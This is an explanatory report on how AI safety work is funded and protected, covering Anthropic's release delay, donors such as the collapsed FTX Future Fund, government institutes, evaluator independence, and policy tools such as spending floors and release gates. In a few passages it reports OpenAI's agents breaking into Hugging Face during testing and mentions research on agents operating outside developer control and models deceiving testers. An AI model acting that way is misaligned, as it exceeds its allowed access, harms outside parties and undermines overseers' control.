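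Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now means losing about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

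Anthropic also moved people. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already reassigned dozens of technical staff, most from teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

A hundred people is only about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but it is a larger share of the teams that build models or work on safety. If the company had 1,000 people building models and 400 working on safety, moving 100 from the first group to the second would increase the safety staff by 25% and reduce the model builders by 10%. Hiring 100 new safety researchers would increase the safety staff by the same amount without slowing the model builders. An engineer who has spent years training models may also need months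 to become useful in interpretability, though much less time to help with monitoring.

Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Presumably a longer wait would put it at too great a disadvantage unless its competitors had to wait as well.

The same reasoning explains why Amodei wants a law to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, even though Anthropic had dropped a similar rule for itself in February. The company seems to accept such a rule if everyone has to follow it, and to prefer making its own decisions until then.

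In October, Anthropic had told investors that it wouldn't slow down alone, but in November it slowed down alone for six weeks. This shows that executives may delay a model even when no rule forces them to. They may also have wanted to answer their critics. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of the listing.

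### Why did the shares rise?

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, up $14.57, or 15.9%. The rise is compatible both with the view that investors reward safety and with the opposite view.

The weekend before, people in the industry had been spreading rumours that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption, the codes that protect data on the internet. Anthropic hadn't confirmed this, and some experts thought the claims were exaggerated or mistaken. But an investor who believed them might have bought the shares for that reason alone. If the rumours had raised the price by 20% and the delay had lowered it by 4%, the shares would still have ended the day about 15% higher.

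The timing doesn't show whether the announcement caused the rise. It was already public when the market opened, and the shares opened about 7% higher, then gained roughly another 8% by the close. Investors may have needed a few hours to absorb an essay of more than 4,000 words, or they may have been reacting to something else.

A standard way to separate the causes is to subtract the part of the rise that the wider market explains, then compare the rest with how much the shares usually move in a day for other reasons. If the market had risen by 2% that day and Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the market, the market would explain 4 percentage points of the rise and leave 11.9. A remainder that large would be very unusual if the shares typically moved by 4% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, but much less surprising if they typically moved by 8%. Anthropic's shares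 had traded on only six earlier days, too few to reliably estimate either their usual movements or their link to the market.

Even if the essay caused the whole rise, investors may not have been rewarding safety. They learned from the essay that a new model was almost ready to train and that Anthropic felt secure enough to give up six weeks. They may have thought the rules Amodei proposed would hurt smaller competitors more than Anthropic. Some may also have decided that a serious accident had become less likely, and only this last reason would count as rewarding safety.

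One day's trading does show that the delay wasn't bad enough news to outweigh everything else investors heard, which matters to executives who fear that any delay will sink the share price. It doesn't show how investors would react to a six-month delay, or to one in a quarter with weak sales.

### How easily could the companies reverse these measures?

The table ranks the measures roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse. The order is a judgement, because neither company has published the rules for ending most of them.

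| Measure | How the company could reverse it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Refuse requests for compute | Very little, because nobody had agreed how to count it |
| OpenAI's shift of 5% to 10% of compute | Move the chips back at a quarterly reassessment | Very little, because outsiders wouldn't see it |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Cover less work or check it less thoroughly | Staff would notice, and another break-in would be hard to excuse |
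| Training pauses, Anthropic's delay and the halted GPT-6.1 Astra | Resume training or release the model | Publicity, and objections from staff |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Rewrite the policy, as it did in February 2026 | The new text is public |
| Staff moves at both companies | Reassign people again | It takes weeks or months and disrupts both teams |
| Tighter protection of Anthropic's models against theft | Loosen access or remove the controls | The company has already paid to set them up, and they protect its most valuable property |

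A company can easily end a pause, but it can't get back the weeks it has already given up. By contrast, the value of shifting compute to safety depends mostly on how long the shift lasts. If OpenAI moved 10% of its compute to safety for three months and then moved it back, safety would have gained only 2.5% of a year's compute. Similarly, a quarter of OpenAI's engineers working on security for a month adds up to about 2% of a year's engineering time.

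What happens when nobody makes a decision also matters. OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, so a safety team has to defend its share each time. A monitor built into the training software keeps running until someone switches it off. Similarly, Anthropic's reassigned staff moved indefinitely, so an executive would have to order them back. But over time, a company can undo such a move without an order by not replacing the safety staff who leave.

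Anthropic was due to decide in January whether to extend its delay. Extending it would be harder than announcing it, because rivals would by then have had six more weeks to catch up.

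## What happens to safety work paid for from outside the companies?

Safety work with outside funding can continue when a company cuts its own safety spending, but the funding is often short-term and can end suddenly. A donor may change priorities or lose their wealth, and a new government may want its AI institute to do something different. Some of the largest donors also got part of their wealth from AI companies, so a slump in the industry could hurt safety work inside and outside the companies at once.

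### Private donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is probably the largest private funder of AI safety work. Most of its money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. Typical grants under its *Request for Proposals* on AI policy and law were $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years.

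A group with a two-year grant has to start looking for its next one after about a year, and it can't guarantee a new researcher a permanent job. The policy call closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving expected its giving in this area to keep growing that year, but it also decided that its staff would spend more of their time finding gaps and filling them. Total funding could therefore rise while groups its staff don't know find it harder to get grants.

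The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Smaller funds help individuals and new projects, but they can be unreliable. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists one that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 and says its money may arrive late because the fund is in transition. A delay of a few months can have the same effect as a refusal for a researcher without a salary.

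Donors can also change their minds. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several subjects, including research into whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. It was still wealthy and still supported AI safety, but groups working on the dropped subjects had to find other donors.

Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, so the AI boom has probably given them more to donate, and a crash would leave them with less. A crash would also push companies to cut spending, and they might start with research that brings in no sales.

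### The collapse of the Future Fund

The clearest case of a donor's fortune disappearing is that of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022, he and several colleagues launched the Future Fund to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. They planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September they had committed about $160 million.

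FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. That week the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had already hired people or turned down other funding because they expected the money.

Grantees could lose even money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments it made before it failed. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, and the administrators later sought the center's records. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects concerned with AI risk, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team,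 chose to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

Open Philanthropy filled part of the gap by inviting applications from people who had lost Future Fund money. But it also became more selective about new grants for work on long-term risks, partly because its donors' wealth had fallen with the stock market that year. Nonlinear, a much smaller group, offered emergency grants of up to $10,000. Neither could replace a Future Fund donor who had talked about giving $1 billion a year.

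FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, in 2022. The bankruptcy forced safety charities to repay grants, but Anthropic kept its funding because FTX had bought shares. The administrators sold those shares to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

If Bankman-Fried had moved $1 billion into a separate foundation at the start, it might have survived an ordinary business failure at FTX. But he was later convicted of fraud, and the administrators could have tried to recover customers' money from the foundation. A grant recipient can protect itself better by keeping several donors and enough savings to survive losing one.

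### Governments

Government money depends on politics rather than on one person's fortune. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in early 2023 the United Kingdom announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the institute kept its funding, but the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work by dropping bias, which the government had promised to study two years earlier.

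The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants and computing power to outside researchers. It began in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. By February 2026, further contributions, including one from OpenAI, had raised the total to about £27 million. With so many backers, the project could survive losing one. But some of them are the companies whose models the research is meant to make safer, so the project isn't fully independent of their budgets.

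The American equivalent has a much smaller budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, which implies about $80 million for the latter. Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend the US centre's annual budget in just over two hours and the UK institute's in about 18 hours.

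The US centre has problems besides money. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. It has changed its name twice since 2023 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could make the centre soften its findings, while others think it could bring more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

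Governments also fund university research, where safety is a small part of AI funding. The US National Science Foundation gave about 6% of its AI funding to robustness (making models work reliably in unfamiliar conditions) and about 2% to interpretability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority* reports that total federal spending on AI research was well under $4 billion a year and that further cuts were coming.

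Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in making AI trustworthy could be justified. They considered various assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026).

Break-even analysis works backwards. Instead of predicting what a programme will achieve, it asks how much the programme would have to achieve to cover its cost. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and its only benefit is to make one possible disaster less likely. It breaks even when

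reduction in probability × loss from the disaster = $10 billion

If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the programme has to lower its probability by one percentage point to break even, for example from 5% to 4%. For a $100 billion disaster, the reduction has to be ten points, which is impossible if the risk starts at 5%. US agencies value saving a life at $10 million, so the programme would also break even if it saved 1,000 lives.

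For a disaster that killed everyone in the United States, the necessary reduction in risk would be about three in a million. Jones's calculations favoured large spending for much the same reason. But a programme might not achieve even that reduction. If the money went to research that no developer used, the risk wouldn't fall. A government would also need enough good researchers to spend $10 billion well. Spread over five years, that would be $2 billion a year, more than half of what the US government was spending on all AI research.

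### Grants from the AI companies

AI companies also fund outside safety work. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. The money came from the companies and several philanthropists, including Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund until the institute closed in 2025. The Forum then took over, so the companies' own association now manages grants meant to support independent work.

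The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could give far more. In 2026 it committed $1 billion to expand its grants, according to Boston 25 News, though not all of that will go to AI safety because the foundation also supports causes such as health. Its stake in OpenAI gives it great wealth on paper, but it can't spend the value of its shares until it sells them, and that value would fall if OpenAI's did.

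Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. It plans to give the fund 5% of its shares, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% of a baseline that Anthropic had not yet announced, according to The National.

If the company were worth $1 trillion, close to its valuation when investors bought shares earlier in the year, the first 5% would be worth $50 billion. If $1 trillion were also the baseline and the company's value rose by half to $1.5 trillion, the fund could hold 7%, worth $105 billion, more than double its original value. If the company's value instead fell to $500 billion before the fund received any extra shares, the fund's 5% would be worth $25 billion, leaving it with less to give at a time when Anthropic would be under more pressure to cut its own research.

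The fund is a company that Anthropic will own, not a charitable foundation. US foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their endowment each year, which on $50 billion would be $2.5 billion. This rule doesn't apply to Anthropic's fund, which could legally give nothing in a bad year and is therefore far from ring-fenced. In an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf described the announcement as more an intention to act later than an action now.

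Anthropic has also said little about what the fund will support. It mentioned the effects of AI on jobs and ruled out lobbying and political donations. The fund could become one of the world's richest charities without paying for any research on the safety of AI models.

### Who can pay an evaluator?

An organisation that tests AI models has to be especially careful about whose money it takes. If a developer pays for the tests and can choose another tester next time, the tester has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

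METR avoids the most obvious version of this conflict by taking no money from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations, including some from foundations and from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Losing one funder would be less dangerous for METR than for a group that relies on Coefficient Giving alone.

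METR has tightened its rules on donations as AI companies' staff have become richer. It used to be open to donations from AI company employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding, as Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it no longer accepts any donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

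The stricter rule means giving up a lot of potential funding. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, worth billions of dollars, but METR can't take any of that money while they work at Anthropic. Many of the people who could give the most to AI safety are now people whose donations an independent evaluator has to refuse.

METR also competes with the same companies for staff. Barnes wrote that its recruitment depended partly on fundraising because AI companies were offering "skyrocketing" pay. Suppose an evaluator has $10 million a year for researchers. It can hire 20 people at $500,000 each, but only ten if competition with AI companies doubles salaries. A company can therefore weaken independent testing by paying its own staff more, even if it doesn't cut a grant or refuse a test.

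An evaluator that refuses companies' money still needs access to their models. METR uses the models free of charge, and it can't test one that a developer won't let it use. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises that its reports on companies will disclose any remaining conflicts.

Outside evaluators can have limited access to the models they test. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it didn't have the final version. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the Center's conclusion that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version and being free to train the model further. Several companies later gave METR free computing and informal access, but still no formal agreements that guaranteed access.

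Companies can still limit evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might not get to test the next model. Confidentiality may make this pressure harder to see. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they use codenames to discuss it. This protects the secrets METR needs companies to share, but the public might never find out if a company called off a planned test.

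Other organisations have relied more on disclosure than on refusing company money. Epoch AI accepted money from OpenAI to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and gave OpenAI access to most of the problems and solutions. Its contract kept it from revealing the funding until OpenAI announced results for a new model in December 2024, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open. There was no sign that the payment had changed the scores, but outsiders had less reason to trust them. According to Epoch AI's *Support us*, the organisation doesn't lobby or promote a particular view on AI policy, but this addresses a different threat to its independence.

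Disclosure lets readers judge a conflict of interest without removing it. A ban on company money does remove one conflict, but it leaves the evaluator with less funding. Neither policy gives an evaluator the right to test a model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* argues for enforceable standards and independent oversight because companies can withdraw voluntary commitments.

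### Would the companies have paid anyway?

Some people who think about where to donate worry that outside funding just saves AI companies money. If a charity pays for a filter that a company was going to build next year anyway, the company can use its own engineers for something else, so the charity has in effect helped to pay for the company's other work.

The earlier example of a company facing a possible $2 billion accident shows how complete this replacement could be. The company's best choice was to spend $69 million on safety. Suppose donors now pay for exactly the same kind of work, and the company knows how much they spend.

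| Donors spend | Company spends | Total safety spending | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $69 million | $69 million | 2.5% |
| $20 million | $49 million | $69 million | 2.5% |
| $69 million | $0 | $69 million | 2.5% |
| $100 million | $0 | $100 million | 1.4% |

The first $69 million from donors doesn't make the accident any less likely, because the company cuts its own spending by the same amount. Donors who gave $100 million would add only $31 million to the total. To reach the $184 million that would be best for society, donors would have to pay for all of it.

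Real companies don't respond so exactly. They often don't know what charities are funding, and an executive who has hired a safety team won't dismiss it just because a university publishes a similar paper. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group) points to medical research, where National Institutes of Health funding led to more patents without driving out private investment. That is encouraging, but drug companies can sell what they develop from public research. AI developers can't sell most safety research in the same way, so they have less reason to add their own money.

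Outside research can do more good by finding better methods than by adding more of the same work. If it made every dollar of the company's safety spending twice as effective, the company would spend $52 million instead of $69 million, but the probability of an accident would still fall from 2.5% to 1.25%.

Better methods can even lead a company to spend more. In the same example, a company whose measures were only a quarter as effective would spend nothing. If outside researchers doubled the effectiveness of those measures, the company would spend $69 million and cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Donors who want to avoid replacing company money therefore have a reason to fund early research on problems that companies have neglected because no good method exists yet.

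A more troubling version of the replacement argument is that preventing small, visible accidents can delay the spending that would prevent larger ones. OpenAI moved compute and engineers to safety after its agents broke into Hugging Face, not when its own employees warned about monitoring. If outside safety work had prevented the break-in, OpenAI might have kept its earlier level of spending, and politicians might have paid less attention.

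But nobody can ensure that accidents stay small. The Hugging Face break-in harmed another company, and the next one could harm a hospital. An accident can also lead a company to fix one flaw while ignoring others. The argument is a better reason to investigate and publicise accidents that do happen than to leave a known danger in place. It is also a weak objection to research that companies aren't already doing, such as ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an AI treaty.

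The best reply to the replacement argument is that some work is valuable only if someone independent does it. According to Barnes, METR's role includes judging companies' arguments that their models are safe. Even if Anthropic hired ten times as many people to check its claims about Claude, a competitor or regulator would still want to hear from someone Anthropic doesn't pay.

Some independent work also needs information from several competitors. METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside frontier developers might operate outside their developers' control, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Each company would be reluctant to show its internal systems to the other three, so donors who fund such a study are paying for work that no single company could have done alone.

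An independent project can still be of little use. An evaluator could repeat a test a company has already done well, or spend a year studying a model that its developer replaces in the meantime. Government institutes and charities also have their own priorities, and their staff may hope to work for an AI company one day.

Policy work is probably the hardest outside work for companies to replace. Companies sometimes support regulation, but they have little reason to pay a charity to campaign for rules they oppose. Anthropic's fund can't pay for lobbying, and Epoch AI chooses not to lobby. Groups that want stricter laws therefore depend heavily on private donors, and if those donors lose interest, companies are unlikely to fund the work instead.

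## Which arrangements keep safety spending up?

Safety spending is most secure when the people who would gain from cutting it can't do so. A release gate probably protects spending on testing best, as long as someone outside the company sets the standard. A ring-fenced fund is better suited to long-term research. Most of the new AI laws require documents, which a company can write without spending much on safety.

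The table compares the main arrangements on the same four questions.

| Arrangement | Can outsiders measure it? | Who can undo it? | What does it cost the company? | Has it worked elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Only with auditors inside the company | Executives if it is a pledge, legislators if it is a law | Whatever the money or chips would otherwise have earned | It raised spending by US health insurers, but not always usefully |
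| Ring-fenced fund | Yes, from its balance | Only trustees and a regulator, if the rules are strict | Cash in advance | Mostly, for closing US nuclear plants |
| Release gate | The delay is easy to see, the quality of testing isn't | Whoever sets the standard | Lost or late sales | Yes, for medicines |
| Executive pay | The bonus is, the safety score may not be | The board | Very little | Unclear |
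| Reporting laws | The documents are, the effort behind them isn't | Legislators, and partly the company | Staff time | Too early to tell |
| Liability and insurance | Yes, but mostly after an accident | Courts and legislators | Damages or premiums | Probably, for common accidents |
| Levy | Yes | Legislators | The levy | Governments collect the money but may not use it |

### Spending floors

A spending floor is a minimum amount or share that a company must spend on safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and their colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in 2024.

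A third would be a large increase. Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, and a third of that is about $2 billion. That is more than four times the $450 million that the invented developer in the earlier tables, with the same compute bill, used for safety research, evaluation and testing.

A developer could also bring safety's share of research compute to a third by changing labels. Suppose it has 100 units of research compute and uses 8 for work that is clearly about safety, 30 for work that serves both safety and the product, such as getting models to follow instructions reliably, and 62 for making models more capable. To reach 33%, it could move 25 units to new safety research, or it could relabel 25 of the 30 mixed units as safety and change nothing else. It could also relabel 40 units of training as "product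 development", which would reduce the research total to 60 units, so that only 20 would need to be labeled safety.

An auditor would struggle to prove that the company had cheated, because much research serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, Bengio and colleagues want the one-third share for safety to cover work on making models more robust, which customers also want.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposes a way around this problem in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to publish the results and nearly all the code from the compute they count towards the floor. Auditors would then mainly check whether companies had published the work, and wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment was about safety.

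Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would give a company a $25 million advantage if it kept the result secret. If the company had to publish results from its safety compute, rivals could use them too, and the advantage might shrink to $5 million. The company would then lose $5 million by running the experiment on that compute, so it would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research.

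However, publication might discourage researchers from testing safety methods on the company's newest systems, because the code would reveal how those systems work. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions. It would also start the spending floor at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of that money on capabilities, and raise the floor to perhaps 25% once the rules worked.

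That cautious start may sacrifice some of the most useful work, since early safety research is the most valuable in Gan's model. But Gan also finds that fixing a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, unless the research also makes models more capable. This overlap between safety and capability research also makes relabelling easy.

A floor also lets the company choose what to give up to meet it. Gan compares taking the compute from customers with taking it from capability research, based on how much service customers would lose. If a developer uses only about 27% of its compute for paying customers, as Anthropic does, customers lose less when the compute comes from capability research. Executives who fear falling behind a rival may still prefer to take it from customers, or from neither.

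Spending floors have a mixed record. OpenAI's 20% pledge failed to get its Superalignment team the chips it expected, but that pledge was voluntary. Since 2011, US law has required health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums, or 85% for large employers' plans, on medical care and improving its quality, and to refund the difference if they fall short.

*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) found that insurers below the legal spending floor raised their spending on claims by nearly as much as they needed to, and premiums didn't fall. Federal examiners also found that some insurers were counting overheads as quality improvement, and the government tightened the definition in 2022. A legal floor can therefore raise the spending it counts, but an AI developer could meet a floor on safety spending with expensive experiments from which it learns little.

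### Ring-fenced funds

Nuclear power offers a stricter model. Dismantling a closed reactor and cleaning up the site costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which the owner must pay after the plant stops earning money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants, requires owners to arrange the funding before a plant starts operating, as the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50 Decommissioning* explains.

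The NRC's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* gives a formula for the minimum. For a pressurised water reactor, the most common US type, with a heat output of P megawatts between 1,200 and 3,400, the minimum in millions of 1986 dollars is

75 + 0.0088P

The owner then multiplies this by 0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B to bring it up to date. L, E and B are the current costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste, each as a multiple of its 1986 level.

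For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, the first formula gives $101.4 million. If labour and energy now cost three times as much as in 1986 and waste burial ten times as much, the multiplier is 4.54 and the minimum is about $460 million. The owner can use a higher estimate but not a lower one, so a manager can't shrink the fund by predicting a cheap clean-up.

An owner can pay the whole sum in advance or build it up in instalments. It can rely on instalments alone only if it can recover the cost through regulated prices or a charge that customers can't avoid. Other owners who pay in instalments also need a guarantee, such as insurance or a promise from a parent company that passes a financial test.

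A government agency or a regulated institution, such as a bank, holds the money in an account outside the owner's control. Unless the owner is a regulated utility, the trustee may not invest the money in the shares or bonds of the owner or any other company that runs reactors. Without this rule, a slump in the nuclear industry could empty the funds just as plants were closing.

Nuclear plant owners report on their decommissioning funds at least every two years, and every year once a plant is within five years of closing. The NRC (1998) introduced regular reports as the industry prepared for deregulation, after which some owners could no longer count on regulated prices to cover the cost of decommissioning.

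The system mostly seems to work. NRC staff concluded from the 2021 reports that every operating or closing reactor had enough money, according to Mondaq. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC’s Oversight of the Adequacy of Decommissioning Trust Funds* (2021) gives reasons to doubt how carefully the staff had been checking. Auditors found missing or incorrect information in 48 of the 55 staff datasheets and reports they examined. Many of the errors were minor, such as a reviewer's missing signature, but 25 datasheets lacked the independent calculation meant to test the owner's figures.

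The NRC also didn't check whether trustees obeyed the investment limits. One company, ZionSolutions, used up its fund in 2018 and had to rely on its richer parent company to finish the work, so the parent's guarantee mattered as much as the fund.

An AI version would also need a formula, perhaps based on what a company spends on training. If a developer had to deposit 5% of the cost of a $2 billion training run before starting it, $100 million would go into the fund. Executives couldn't get that money back in a bad quarter by cancelling research. The trustees would have to be independent and couldn't hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund would meet neither condition, since Anthropic will own it and pay it in Anthropic shares.

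Deciding how to spend the money would be harder than in the nuclear industry, because nobody can say when the work of making AI safe is complete, whereas anyone can see whether a reactor is still standing. The trustees would need experts to choose projects. The projects would need chips, which a fund may not be able to buy quickly, though it could reserve some computing capacity in advance, as developers do.

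Like donations, a compulsory deposit could also replace the company's own safety spending, so the fund would do the most good by paying for independent tests or for research on dangers several years away.

### Release gates

A release gate, which bars a company from releasing a model until required tests are finished, makes cutting testing staff less profitable. Suppose a new model will bring in $50 million a week, and 100 testers who cost $500,000 a year each can finish the tests in four weeks. Without a gate, the company can dismiss half of them, release the model on the same date and save $25 million a year. With a gate, it must wait eight weeks for the remaining testers to finish, and the four-week delay loses it $200 million in sales.

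Testing has become a committed cost, because the company can't make the sales without it. The finance chief may even want to hire more testers. If doubling the team halved the testing time, the company would spend another $50 million a year and gain $100 million in sales from each model.

But easier tests would also save time. If the company persuaded whoever sets the standard to drop half the tests, the original 100 testers would finish in two weeks, and the company would gain the same $100 million without hiring anyone. It therefore has a reason to push for a weaker standard, where before it had a reason to cut the safety budget.

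The US government also weakened a plan for reviewing AI models in 2026. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine advanced models before release. In the order he signed in June, President Trump asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An AI adviser said Trump delayed signing the stricter version after industry objected, PPC Land reports. Anthropic's own promise to pause didn't last either.

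Drug regulation provides the best evidence that requiring approval before sale can get companies to fund safety work. They fund long clinical trials because they can't sell a drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Even so, pressure to be quick affects the FDA. Companies have paid fees towards the cost of its reviews since 1992, and in return it aims to decide by set dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the agency disputed some of their data.

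Boeing shows how much a weaker standard can be worth to a company. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each 737 MAX if pilots needed simulator training to fly it, so it worked hard to persuade the US aviation regulator that they didn't. The regulator agreed, but required the training after two crashes killed 346 people.

A gate also secures funding only for the work it requires. If the rule requires a company to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, executives will fund that test but may still cut research into how later models could deceive their testers. A gate that applies only to sales would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during testing.

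Bengio and colleagues favour a broader requirement that the developer make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep the risk within acceptable limits. Regulators would set those limits and hire outside experts to check the argument. If the developer needed better interpretability research to explain why its model was safe, it would have to fund that research or wait. This would protect more kinds of safety work than a list of tests, but leave more room to dispute whether the company had passed. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press risk assessors to find their models safe, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist that pressure.

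A gate could also be gradual. The US think tank IFP suggests that once automated AI research passes a set danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to move resources from that research to safety or to serving customers. This would cost companies nothing before that point, but once they reached it, they would have a strong reason to dispute the measurement.

### Executive pay

Boards can make executives' pay depend on safety. Microsoft is an example from computer security. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's systems and read US officials' emails. A federal review board blamed avoidable mistakes and a poor security culture. In May 2024, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. The next month, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each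 leader's bonus.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also asked for a smaller bonus that year and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of his shares.

Changes in the share price can easily matter more to an executive than a bonus tied to security. Suppose she has a $10 million bonus, with $3 million based on individual performance, including $1 million for security. If she also holds $70 million in shares, a 1.5% rise in the price is worth $1.05 million to her, more than the whole security payment.

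It is hard to judge whether the pay policy worked. Microsoft said later in 2024 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security, which suggests that executives took it seriously. But the company had started that effort before it changed the bonuses, and customers and the government were also pressing it to improve security. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after its first fix proved incomplete. Some of the flawed code may have been older than the pay policy, so the attack doesn't show that the policy failed.

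For AI, the board would have to choose a measure that executives can't easily improve without improving safety. Rewarding them for having few reported incidents would give them a reason not to look for any. Texas City's record-low injury rate would have earned its managers a good safety score the year before the explosion. It would be safer to reward executives for giving testers the time they ask for and for fixing the problems testers find. A board could also hold back part of the bonus for five years, so that an executive who expected to leave before an accident would still have money at stake.

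### Laws and the White House Accord

Governments have mostly chosen to make developers explain their safety work. The table shows how little the main rules have to do with resources.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main documents | Staff, money or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | No minimum |
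| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same | A share of the regulator's costs |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Safety framework and reports to the EU's AI Office | "Appropriate" resources, with no fixed sum |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Reports to a board committee | An internal team and an outside auditor, of any size |

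The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the company chooses what they are. The company must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

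If a company put a promise about resources in its framework, such as keeping at least 400 people on evaluation and testing, the promise would become enforceable. That gives its lawyers a reason to leave the number out. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this law, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, but making such a change quietly would be harder.

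Under its frontier AI law, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in about 13 minutes. Early proposals would have required outside audits, according to Steptoe, but the final law doesn't. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited".

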